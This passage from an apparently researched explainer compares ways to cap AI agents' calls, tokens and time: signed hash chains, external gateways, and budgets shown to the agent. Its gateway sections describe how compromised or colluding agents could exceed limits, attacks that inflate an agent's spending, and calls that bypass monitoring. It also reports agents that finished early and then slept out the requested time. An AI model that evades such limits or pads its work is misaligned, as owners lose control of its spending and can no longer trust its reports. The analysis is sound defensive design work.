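Registration takes about 36 seconds because MAGIQ uses signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers, and the user's software has to compute a large set of signing keys beforehand. Owners wait this long once for themselves and once for each agent, so an owner with five agents would wait about three and a half minutes in total.

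The difference in time per message, 0.03 milliseconds for MAGIQ against 1.44 for SAGA, may overstate MAGIQ's advantage. SAGA's figure equals the sum of the 1.20 milliseconds that Syros and colleagues report for decrypting a credential and the 0.24 they report for validating it. If an agent decrypts each credential once and uses it for ten requests, the average falls to 0.36 milliseconds. MAGIQ would still be faster, but by a factor of 12 instead of 48. Both times are negligible next to the seconds that a language model takes to write a message.

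MAGIQ needs about 42 times as much data to set up a session, mainly because its certificates and signatures are large. A coordinator that opened sessions with ten agents would exchange almost 0.9 megabytes before doing any work. This could matter on a slow connection or for agents that open many short sessions. Once a session is open, the two systems send nearly the same amount of data per request.

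The figures for a whole task assume one agent in Europe, another in Asia and the registry on the US west coast, with ten requests per session. In both systems, most of the extra time is a single round trip to the registry. The cryptographic work takes about 20 milliseconds in MAGIQ and 7 in SAGA, which leaves roughly 0.16 seconds in each. These figures are estimates, because the researchers ran the protocol software on one workstation and took the network delays from published measurements.

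MAGIQ's tests used three kinds of task: scheduling a meeting, preparing an expense report and writing a blog post. In the two-agent versions, the language models took between 7.3 and 35.5 seconds, so the extra 0.176 seconds added between 0.5% and 2.4% to that time. With one coordinator and two other agents, the extra time rose to 0.336 seconds. All the tasks involved far fewer sessions and agents than a long research project might.

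The formula for MAGIQ's overhead shows how the choice of Q_max affects longer conversations. For *m* requests, the extra time is

(round trip to the registry + 20.33 ms) × ⌈*m* / Q_max⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. In MAGIQ, Q_max is the number of requests that one session allows. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 requests cost:

| Q_max | Trips to the registry | Total extra time | Average per request |
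|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17.0 s | 170 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 s | 17 ms |
| 25 | 4 | 0.68 s | 6.8 ms |
| 50 | 2 | 0.34 s | 3.4 ms |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 s | 1.7 ms |

Raising Q_max from one to ten saves more than 15 seconds. Raising it from ten to 100 saves only another 1.5 seconds, but lets a compromised agent send ten times as many requests between registry checks. A value near ten therefore seems reasonable for this task. Because the number of trips is rounded up, some increases save no time. For 100 requests, a Q_max of 60 requires two trips, the same as a Q_max of 50, so the higher value adds exposure without any benefit.

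Shorter sessions also create more work for the registry, which uses 2.96 milliseconds of computation for each new MAGIQ session. If 100 agents each start a new session every minute, the registry needs about seven minutes of computation a day. If they start one every hour, it needs about seven seconds. One registry could therefore support far more than 100 agents, so the delay for the agents is a stronger reason to avoid very short sessions than the load on the registry.

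### What the security proof covers

According to *MAGIQ*, SAGA has formal proofs for the basic security of its messages but no formal model of how it enforces policies. MAGIQ's proof includes the policies by comparing the protocol with an imaginary version in which a perfectly trustworthy party checks permissions and counts every message. The theorem is that no attacker or outside observer can tell the two apart, even with a quantum computer. It covers registration, permission to start a session, two-agent sessions and one-to-many sessions.

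The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that hash functions behave like random functions. It also assumes that connections are secure, that the certificate authority is reliable and that all parties can read a trusted clock. The appendix leaves some detailed steps to a fuller version of the paper, so readers cannot yet check the whole argument there.

Both systems make the substantial assumption that the registry follows the protocol, although it may try to learn from the information it handles. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that in SAGA a compromised registry can give out extra keys or ignore a contact policy. The proof also assumes that users are trustworthy, which in practice means trusting the software that signs chains on the owner's behalf. MAGIQ relies on trusted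 hardware to protect that software.

The proof assumes that the attacker takes over agents before the protocol begins. It does not cover an agent that starts out normally and falls under an attacker's control after reading a malicious document. This simplification is common. The message limit may still hold for such an agent, because the counterpart would make the same checks on each message, but the theorem does not establish this.

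The one-to-many proof also covers only direct contact between the coordinator and its counterparts. If the translation agent contacts a dictionary agent before replying, neither the proof nor the researcher's total of 100 covers that conversation.

### When neither agent refuses

MAGIQ guarantees a session's message budget only if at least one of the two agents follows the protocol. The translation agent refuses messages beyond the limit if an attacker controls the coordinator, and the coordinator stops sending at the limit if the attacker controls the translation agent. If both are compromised, they can ignore the chains and exchange any number of messages. The registry would not detect this because it does not receive messages between agents.

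Even without collusion, an agent can fail to enforce a limit because its owner benefits from extra requests. Suppose an agent represents one of the databases that charge the researcher for each call. The database's owner wants to prevent overload, but has no financial reason to refuse the researcher's 101st paid call. SAGA leaves the decision to that owner, since only the receiving side has a contact policy.

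MAGIQ gives the researcher more protection because the researcher's own limit is part of the signed chain. A coordinator that works properly will stop after 100 messages, even if the database would accept more. But if an attacker has taken over the coordinator, only the database can enforce the limit. The limit would then fail if the database's owner didn't check the chain, even if the owner wasn't conspiring with the attacker.

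The chain could still help in a dispute over the bill. If each paid call requires one message, the database can produce valid chain values for only 100 calls, and the researcher could refuse to pay for the rest. The parties would first have to agree that only calls with a valid value are payable, which *MAGIQ* does not propose. Refusing to pay would also come too late to prevent other harm, such as the disclosure of private data in the extra messages.

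Both systems also require the other side to take part. They count messages between registered agents, but a literature database may be an ordinary web service that the coordinator calls as a tool. That service does not check hash chains or issue SAGA's credentials, so neither system would count the calls. The researcher could ask the database's owner to put a registered agent in front of the service, but the owner has little reason to do so for one customer. Without the owner's cooperation, the researcher has to enforce the limit on the coordinator's side of the connection.

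## The view that a gateway should keep the running balance

A gateway enforces the limit on the coordinator's side of the connection. The researcher's organisation runs it, and every call the coordinator makes to a database, a tool or another agent passes through it. The gateway keeps the running balance itself, so the limit also works with ordinary web services that do not support hash chains or signed credentials.

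The first argument for a gateway is that limits written in a prompt are unreliable. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the monitor must be outside the model, where the agent cannot bypass or tamper with it. A second language model would be a poor monitor, because it would still read text that the agent controls.

Overspending can also go unnoticed because the agent may still finish its task. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks meant to run up the bill. A hostile website might return a page full of padding, which the agent resends to its model with every later request, or false errors that keep the agent retrying. Either attack would make the bill much larger, but the researcher would still receive the survey.

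### One call through a gateway

Suppose the coordinator has made 37 of its 100 paid calls and wants to search a database. The gateway handles the call in seven steps:

1. **Identify the agent.** The gateway verifies the coordinator's credential instead of trusting a name written in the request.
2. **Find the policy.** It looks up the limits for that identity. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes separate rate limits for each agent, tool and session, so one call may have to pass several.
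3. **Check the balance.** The coordinator has 63 calls left, and its hour has not run out.
4. **Reserve.** The gateway sets one call aside and saves a record of the reservation before it sends anything.
5. **Forward.** It adds the database's API key, which the coordinator never sees, and sends the call.
6. **Settle.** When the response arrives, the gateway moves the reserved call to the total spent.
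7. **Log.** It records the agent, the decision and the cost, then passes the result to the coordinator.

While the call is in progress, the budget satisfies

ceiling = spent + reserved + available
100 = 37 + 1 + 62

Chen and colleagues maintain a more detailed version of this equation for model tokens. Their gateway settles the cost of a call even if the call fails, because the provider may still charge for it. The gateway also checks the result before releasing it to the agent.

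If the connection drops after step 5, the gateway can't determine whether the database ran the search and charged for it. Returning the reserved call to the balance could let the coordinator make 101 paid calls. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the amount reserved until the outcome is clear, and their gateway does not blindly resend the call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only when it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome stays unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

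Both rules keep the agent from exceeding the ceiling, but they can leave it with fewer useful calls. If the database is unreliable, ten dropped connections could use up ten of the coordinator's calls without producing any results.

### Two calls and one left

Steps 3 and 4 have to happen as a single operation. Suppose the coordinator has one call left and sends two at the same moment:

| Moment | Call A | Call B | Stored balance |
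|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads "1 left" | | 1 |
| 2 | | reads "1 left" | 1 |
| 3 | passes, writes 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | passes, writes 0 | 0 |

Both calls pass, so the coordinator makes 101 calls. The stored balance ends at zero, as it would have after a single call, so it does not show that anything went wrong.

An atomic operation, which no other operation can interrupt, prevents this. In a gateway that stores balances in a database table, it could look like this:

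```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE agent = 'research-coordinator'
  AND remaining >= 1;
```

The gateway forwards a call only if this command changes a row. For call A, the command lowers the balance from 1 to 0. When the command then runs for call B, it finds no row with at least one call remaining, so the gateway refuses call B.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with live calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call used 23. In the unprotected version, every sub-agent checked the budget before any of them had recorded its usage, and together they used 69 units in each of 30 trials. When Khan added a lock and a reservation, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget.

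The fix also stopped some calls that the budget could have covered. Khan's software reserved 31 units for each call, so two reservations came to 62, more than the 60 available, and only one sub-agent could run. The two calls would have used only 46. A gateway could let some of these calls run by making them wait instead of refusing them. After the first call settled at 23 units, the remaining 37 would have covered a second reservation.

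Khan set the model to give nearly identical output each time, so the 30 trials show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice.

### When the cost comes afterwards

Model tokens are harder to budget than calls, because the gateway does not know beforehand how many an answer will use. Suppose the coordinator has 1,000 model tokens left and sends its model a prompt of 500. The answer would take 3,500, for a total of 4,000, and the request allows answers of up to 8,000. The gateway has three options:

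| Method | What happens to this call | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charge after the call | It passes, and the balance falls to −3,000 | Overspending |
| Reserve the maximum | The gateway refuses it, because 8,500 is more than 1,000 | Unused budget and fewer parallel calls |
| Cap the output | It passes with an answer of at most 500 | An answer that may stop halfway |

Deducting usage from the balance after each call is the simplest method, but the overshoot grows with the number of parallel calls. If the coordinator sent five such calls at once, all five could pass the budget check and leave it 19,000 model tokens over budget. When Khan tested LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for model calls, with a check after each call, all 30 runs of a task with repeated retries exceeded the budget.

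Reserving the maximum prevents this, provided that the estimate really is a maximum, but a loose estimate can tie up capacity that is never used. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example from Amazon's model service. A request has 4,000 model tokens of input that count towards the quota and allows up to 32,000 of output. Bedrock reserves 36,000 at the start but finally deducts only 9,000. A customer with a limit of 100,000 a minute could start only two of these requests at once, although the final deductions for 11 would fit.

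AWS recommends a lower output limit. With a limit of 1,250 tokens, Bedrock holds only 5,250 units of quota at the start, but the final charge is still 9,000. The initial hold counts each output token as one unit, while the final charge for this model counts it as five. A customer with 6,000 units left could therefore start a request that uses 9,000. This matters little for a limit that refills every minute, but a gateway enforcing a fixed total would have to count each output token as five units in the reservation too, which here means holding 10,250.

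The prompt's cost also needs an estimate. Khan's default method, based on the prompt's length in bytes, reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting the model tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

High reservations leave money unspent near the end of a budget. Khan gave an agent five cents for 40 tasks. His software completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. A call cost about 0.18 cents on average, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more. But the software reserved slightly over one cent per call on average, so none fit within the budget.

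The gateway can use that remainder by capping the output. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, limits the next answer to the number of model tokens left in the budget. The gateway should subtract the prompt first, because if the coordinator had 1,000 tokens left and was allowed an answer of 1,000 on top of a prompt of 500, the call could overspend by 500. The cap may also make the answer useless by cutting it short. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, one version of Bedrock stops the model in the middle of an answer when the customer reaches the output quota. Half a translation may be worth little to the researcher, who still has to pay for it.

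Reserving and capping both depend on the model provider to enforce the output limit. Khan warns that some reasoning models generate hidden text that the provider bills for but the limit does not cover. For those models, he recommends relying first on the provider's own reasoning controls, with the external budget as a backup.

For a fixed spending limit, the researcher would do best to reserve the maximum and set a realistic limit on answer length. Charging afterwards is acceptable for a rate limit, because an occasional overshoot does less harm there.

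### Tests against attacks on the budget

Chen and colleagues tested a gateway that reserves the maximum. They ran simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking, with and without their system. Both versions followed the same plan for each task, but only the version with the system had a budget. The system gave each step one allowance, which an agent could not renew by retrying the step or changing its identity.

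The benefit depended heavily on the attack. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the largest oversized tool outputs raised usage to 912,800 model tokens without the system, while usage with it never exceeded 219,300 at any output size. The system helped much less against false errors, reducing usage from 218,300 to 207,200 tokens at the highest intensity. Against repeated padding, it reduced usage by 22.5% at the highest intensity, but the share of tasks completed also fell from 57% to 43%.

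Agents would have completed far fewer tasks if the system had only refused further calls. Chen and colleagues reserved part of the total budget at the start for resuming interrupted steps, and nothing could refill this reserve. Across the three attacks, agents completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the reserve and between 21% and 31% without it. A gateway that enforces a hard limit should therefore reserve part of the budget for finishing work that the limit interrupts.

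These figures cover the whole system, which also verifies each step and detects repeated failures, so they do not show how much of the saving came from the gateway's budget alone.

### Bounded Agents

Muruaga uses a gateway to limit kinds of harm that a call count would miss. At the start of a session, the infrastructure creates a signed envelope that lists the agent's permissions, its purpose and its budget. The gateway holds this envelope and narrows it whenever the agent delegates. The budget has six ceilings:

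- the depth of delegation
- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agent's actions could do
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing.

The blast radius works like a budget, with the score of each change counting toward a ceiling. Muruaga's example scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.88 for a production database. With a ceiling of 1, an agent could change seven calendar entries or one production database, but not both.

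None of the six ceilings directly limits calls or minutes. The researcher could set the coordinator's deadline through the envelope's expiry time, but would have to add the 100-call limit separately.

Muruaga's rules deny an action if any required data are missing, whereas Microsoft's Agent OS specification can let a call through if the call count is missing. Muruaga's rules also require suspension if an action would exceed a ceiling. The gateway updates the budget atomically before each action and denies the action if it can't reach the log.

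The full authorization check took a median of 0.05 milliseconds. The 99th percentile was 0.24 milliseconds on an idle computer and 0.35 to 0.43 milliseconds when other programs were running. These measurements exclude network time and the time to fetch a policy from another machine or write to an external log, so a deployed gateway would take longer.

Muruaga's impressive attack results come from testing the whole design, not the budget ceilings alone. In one experiment, he inserted malicious calls directly into the agent's work, as if an attacker controlled the model. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. Muruaga attributes the blocked attacks to rules about combinations of actions, human approval and the purpose of the task, not to the budget ceilings. The loss of 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points in completed tasks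 also reflects all the checks together. In the most direct test of a budget, which was much smaller, an agent with a limit of two transfers tried to make three, and the gateway blocked the attempt.

### A commercial example

The software company MuleSoft sells a gateway with a rate limit for messages in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different developers communicate. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy* gives an example with these settings:

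```yaml
maximumTokens: 10000
timePeriodInMilliseconds: 60000
keySelector: "#[attributes.principal]"
```

This allows 10,000 model tokens a minute. The gateway counts usage separately for each value the key selector produces. Here the value is the authenticated user, so five agents working under the researcher's login would share the 10,000 tokens. The selector can also use a client identifier from the request's header, which could give each agent its own limit if the gateway verifies the identifier.

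When a caller exceeds the limit, the gateway returns HTTP error 429, "Too Many Requests". The response also includes the limit, the amount remaining and the time until reset. If the key selector does not produce a text value, the gateway returns error 400, so a request without an identity cannot avoid the count.

MuleSoft's *A2A Token Based Rate Limit Policy* for version 0.3.0 of the protocol uses a fixed window that starts with the first request, so an agent can use almost two allowances within seconds of a reset. The policy for version 1.0 uses a sliding window. Sliding windows generally count tokens used over the most recent period, which avoids this problem.

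Both versions can let a caller use more tokens than it has left. The older one lets a request through whenever the balance is above zero and counts the answer against the next request. The newer one checks the size of the request first, but it cannot count the answer before the model has written it. A caller with 100 model tokens left could ask a ten-token question and receive a 5,000-token answer.

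The gateway's count can also differ considerably from the model provider's bill. MuleSoft counts all text with the tokenizer for GPT-4o mini, the software that divides text into tokens. If an agent runs on another model, that model's tokenizer may divide the same text differently. MuleSoft also leaves out files because the protocol does not send them directly to the model, but an agent may open a file and pass its contents to the model.

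Work inside the receiving agent may cause the largest difference between the gateway's token count and the provider's bill. If the coordinator sends a 50-token question, the translation agent might call its own model 20 times before it answers. The gateway between the two agents counts only the question and the answer, while the provider bills for all 20 calls, including the instructions and earlier results in each prompt.

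Even a gateway that reads the provider's own figures has to interpret them. The *Release notes* for agentgateway, an open-source gateway, explain that some providers count text stored from earlier requests as input and others don't. Before version 1.5, the same prompt could therefore use up a limit faster with one provider than with another. A provider's count of quota used may also differ from what it bills. In another AWS example, a request uses 1,500 units of quota, but the customer pays for only 1,100 model tokens. MuleSoft's policy is therefore better suited to limiting traffic than to enforcing a spending limit.

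### Calls that bypass the gateway

The most serious objection is that a gateway can count only the calls that reach it. An agent that can run programs might contact a database directly, and a developer might add a tool without connecting it to the gateway.

For paid calls, the simplest remedy is to give the API keys only to the gateway. The coordinator can still try to contact the database, but the database will reject a call without a key. Chen and colleagues rely on this arrangement but exclude bypass attacks from their tests, so their results do not show how well it works. The arrangement also does not limit calls to free services that need no key.

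Network rules cover those services too. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes operating-system rules that allow an agent to connect only to the gateway's address. These rules are stronger than asking developers to send every tool call through a wrapper, even if software checks the code for unwrapped calls. That software can find calls that developers forgot to wrap, but not calls made within third-party libraries or constructed while the program runs.

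It is hard to check every path by which an agent can act. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents an experimental operating system that checks agents' actions in its kernel, the core of the system. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the checks covered all 123 paths. A later test found 59 paths, with checks on 43, and the paper withdrew the claim. An organisation that relies on a gateway should therefore test for unchecked paths instead of assuming that the design leaves none.

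None of these measures reaches another company's machines, so the researcher's gateway cannot count the paid calls that the translation agent makes.

### Failure and delay

A gateway is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, the organisation must either block all the agents or let them act without limits. Muruaga's rule of denying an action when the log is unavailable protects the budget, but it also means that a log outage stops all work. A firm spending limit justifies an hour's interruption to the literature survey, but it may not justify interrupting an agent that controls urgent repairs for that long.

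If the gateway saves each reservation before forwarding the call, it can recover its balances after a restart. Running several copies of the gateway reduces the risk of an outage, but the copies must share one balance, which brings back the race between parallel calls on a larger scale. Extra copies also do not help if an attacker takes over the gateway, which holds the API keys and can change every balance. Muruaga assumes that no such takeover happens, as do Chen and colleagues.

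Delay is a smaller problem for budgets than for other rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that checking an agent's purpose, delegation chain and data sources may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, such checks would add ten seconds to the coordinator's 100 paid calls, which is little in an hour-long task. The delay could be much more noticeable for an agent that makes hundreds of quick calls.

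The paper suggests a fast path for familiar, low-risk calls and a full check for the rest. On the fast path, a gateway could, for example, use a cached record that the coordinator may use a particular database. It would still have to check the budget on every call, because each call changes the balance, but that check needs only a comparison and a subtraction.

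## The view that the agent should manage its own budget

A gateway can refuse the coordinator's 101st paid call, but it does not affect how the coordinator uses the first 100. If the coordinator uses them all to find papers, none are left for translation, and the researcher's survey is only half finished even though the gateway enforced the limit correctly.

An agent told it has 15 calls left can choose a shorter plan, save its notes or warn its owner that the task won't fit. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *BAGEN* that an agent needs to estimate its own resource use to decide when to give up on a hopeless task or ask for more resources.

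Showing an agent its remaining budget helps it plan but doesn't enforce the limit, because the model may still ignore the balance. How well agents keep to a budget they are shown still matters, because it determines how often the gateway has to stop them.

### Why time is harder than counts

The coordinator's past calls appear in its context, so it can count them, at least until the software shortens the context to save space. It can't track time this way, because the text a language model receives shows the time only if a tool result or a message includes it.

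*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that training gives a model information about how long people take over many tasks, but not about how fast the model itself runs. Writing 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre chip, eight through an online service or 20 on consumer hardware, and the model can't detect which it is running on.

Tools add to the uncertainty. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the length of a task with *N* steps as

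total time = Σ (generation time + tool time), summed over the *N* steps

and the agent knows neither part in advance. If each database search takes 50 seconds, the coordinator can make at most 72 searches in a row within its hour, so the time budget runs out before the quota. At two seconds each, 100 searches take under four minutes and the quota runs out first. The coordinator should choose its searches more carefully in the first case, but it can only find out which case applies by timing a few.

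Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long 68 tasks would take them, with no clock available. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 seemed to judge duration by difficulty. In 11 pairs where the task labeled harder finished sooner, it correctly picked the slower task only twice.

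The models' estimates were no better after the tasks were finished. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight seconds, and 30 seconds for some tasks with tools that had taken ten minutes.

Newer models make the same kind of error when they have no clock, but they read clocks well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the command-line software that developers normally use with them. They asked each agent how long it had taken to finish each of 23 tasks. Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07 when it could see the timestamps and tool-call durations in its session. Without these clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. An owner can therefore easily remove much of this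 problem by telling the agent the time.

### Showing the agent what remains

Knowing the time is only useful if the agent changes its behaviour in response. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on the salary, holidays and other terms of a job offer. The software deducted time for each message as if spoken at 150 words a minute. In one version, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, every message also showed how many seconds remained.

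The countdown raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 4% to 32% with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The offers were about as good as before, but the agents accepted them far more often.

When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. So the model could negotiate well enough, and it had enough room to do so under the clock, where negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, more than the five that were sufficient under the message limit. This suggests that agents pace themselves better with a message limit than with a deadline, although the comparison is not exact, because a message limit also removes any reason to keep messages short.

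However, repeated reminders that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency produced more deals than a countdown of the exact seconds left. Part of the agents' difficulty was therefore turning a number into a decision to settle. A gateway that reports "12 calls left" might work better if it also told the coordinator to start writing up, though the experiments did not test a countdown and a reminder together.

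In May 2026 Sehgal and colleagues also tried telling agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown | Agent told to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |

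Tracking helped two models but not GPT-5-mini. In a further run without the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of deals without instructions to track time and between 21% and 60% with them. Sehgal and colleagues don't explain why, but the estimates themselves may have taken up time. Long reasoning took up time for Qwen3-8B, which closed 31% of deals with reasoning switched off and none with it on.

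The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal with or without it, so its results show little about its sense of time. All ten configurations use models that are now old, and the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

### Estimating what a task still needs

To warn the researcher in time, the coordinator has to predict how much of the budget the rest of the task will use. Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They let each model finish its tasks without a budget, then replayed the record step by step. At each step, they asked the same model either to give a range for the remaining cost or to say that the task was impossible within the limit.

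The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required several searches, repairs to real software and a simulated warehouse. In every combination of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. Gemini did best, in the warehouse, but even there its ranges contained the true figure only half the time. Success at a task did not reliably predict accurate estimates. Opus answered the most search questions correctly, but Sonnet's ranges on those questions were more often right.

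The models also recognised failure late. On attempts that would eventually fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Such an agent would usually tell the researcher at call 60 that the task was feasible, and change its answer sometime after call 80.

If the software had stopped each attempt at the model's first "impossible", it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the model tokens spent on failed attempts, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings are surprisingly large given how late the models became pessimistic, probably because the rule acts on the first warning, even if the model would have withdrawn it a step later. Savings would have been smallest for Opus because it raised a warning in only 62 of its 169 failed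 attempts, compared with 124 of 215 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

An owner may not need the model's estimate for everything. Lin and colleagues compared the warehouse estimates with a simple projection that assumes the remaining steps will cost as much as the past ones:

remaining cost = (cost so far ÷ steps done) × total steps − cost so far

If the coordinator has used 30 calls on 10 of 25 topics, projecting the same rate gives 45 more calls for the other 15. The models' estimates were usually better than this projection for storage space, but the projection was often just as good for money. Ordinary software could calculate it from the gateway's count and show it to the agent. The projection requires a known number of steps, which an open-ended survey may not have.

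Training improved some of these skills more than others. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still feasible, but even after training, its estimated ranges contained the amount of budget actually used only 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task kept at most 36% of their score on another. Because Lin and colleagues used recordings, the results do not show whether an agent would act on such estimates if it made them while working, or how much of its budget making them would use.

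Forecasts of time tend to be wrong in the opposite direction. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how many minutes a task would take and then timed them in a separate run, 83% of Sol's forecasts were too high, as were 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions, so their findings are compatible, but together they rule out a simple correction such as doubling the agent's prediction. An owner would have to calibrate each model separately for time and for model tokens.

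### Working to a time limit

An agent that forecasts badly may still keep to a time it has been given. Ma and colleagues tested this on mathematics and science questions. They timed each model on each question without a limit, then gave it 75% of that time and a tool that reported the seconds elapsed. This table shows how often the models finished on time:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH (easier mathematics) |
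|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 43.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

GPT-5.1 used the timer on only 40% of the AIME questions and 8% of the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it every time but still finished only a third of the AIME questions within the time limit.

The training had two stages. Qwen3-8B first learned from examples of work finished on time, which accounted for most of the improvement: its AIME rate reached 46.7% at this stage. Then it practised with a reward. A late answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer on time earned a small fixed amount. A correct answer on time earned more, including a bonus proportional to

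sin(π/2 × time used ÷ time allowed)

The bonus grows with the time used. A correct answer gets 71% of the full bonus at half the allowed time and all of it at the deadline. This suits a user who wants the most thorough answer possible within the time limit. It would suit the researcher less if the coordinator ran on a machine rented by the minute, because a slower answer gets a larger bonus than an equally correct quick one.

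These limits lasted seconds. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the model had 5.31 seconds and checked the timer twice. AgentTime is closer to the coordinator's situation. It has 222 tasks from 18 existing test sets, and the requested times range from one minute to 60 hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended each task description with a request to work on the task for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time.

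| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Earlier | Later | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 |

If asked to work for one hour, Astra would run for about 51 or 71 minutes with its typical error, and Fable for 21 minutes or nearly three hours. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work such as optimisation, which is similar to a literature survey.

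The difference came mainly from the model. When the researchers swapped the surrounding software in a smaller test, Fable still finished on time in only 1% of runs. But Astra's on-time rate fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code. A change of model provider may explain part of that fall, but an owner who changes the surrounding software should still test the agent again.

A time budget is a maximum, though, and AgentTime asked agents to fill a period. Finishing early would not break the researcher's limit. If only late runs count as failures, the agents' failure rates are much closer, at 34% for Astra, 41% for Fable and 48% for Sol. Most of Astra's late runs were small overruns on short requests. The study also never told agents that they must not exceed a given time, and an agent asked to work for a full hour has less reason to stop at 59 minutes than one told not to exceed an hour.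 Each task was run only once for each requested time, so chance may explain some individual results.

Some of the long overruns happened because the agent started timing itself late. Asked to answer a chemistry question in 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It counted from that point and answered after 15 minutes. Stating the deadline as a clock time, such as 13:00, might prevent this mistake, since the agent would not need to know when it started.

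An agent asked to fill the time often stops making progress before the end. Among 49 on-time Astra runs on practical tasks, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Each agent scored higher when asked to work for the longest time rather than the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks. For most tasks, the researcher would do better to ask the coordinator to stop when it has finished, and by the deadline at the latest.

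### Budgets in current products

Model developers now offer both budgets that advise the model and budgets that stop it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the model sees as it works. Avilla's *Budgets* (2026) describes a separate spending cap that Anthropic's platform enforces. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* covers a feature that keeps its coding agent working towards an objective until it succeeds, gets stuck or reaches a budget.

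| Limit | What it covers | Advice or hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's task budget | Model tokens over a whole task | Advice |
| Anthropic's max_tokens setting | Model tokens written in one request | Hard stop, which cuts off the answer |
| Anthropic's session budget | List price of one agent session | Hard stop, which pauses the session |
| OpenAI's goal budget | Work towards one objective | Partly each |

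As of June 2026, Anthropic's task budget was a test feature for four models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and did not work in Claude Code. Anthropic calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. For a hard cap, Anthropic suggests adding max_tokens, but that setting applies to each request separately, so an agent with a limit of 128,000 tokens could write up to 1.28 million in ten requests. The session budget is the better choice for an owner who needs a firm total.

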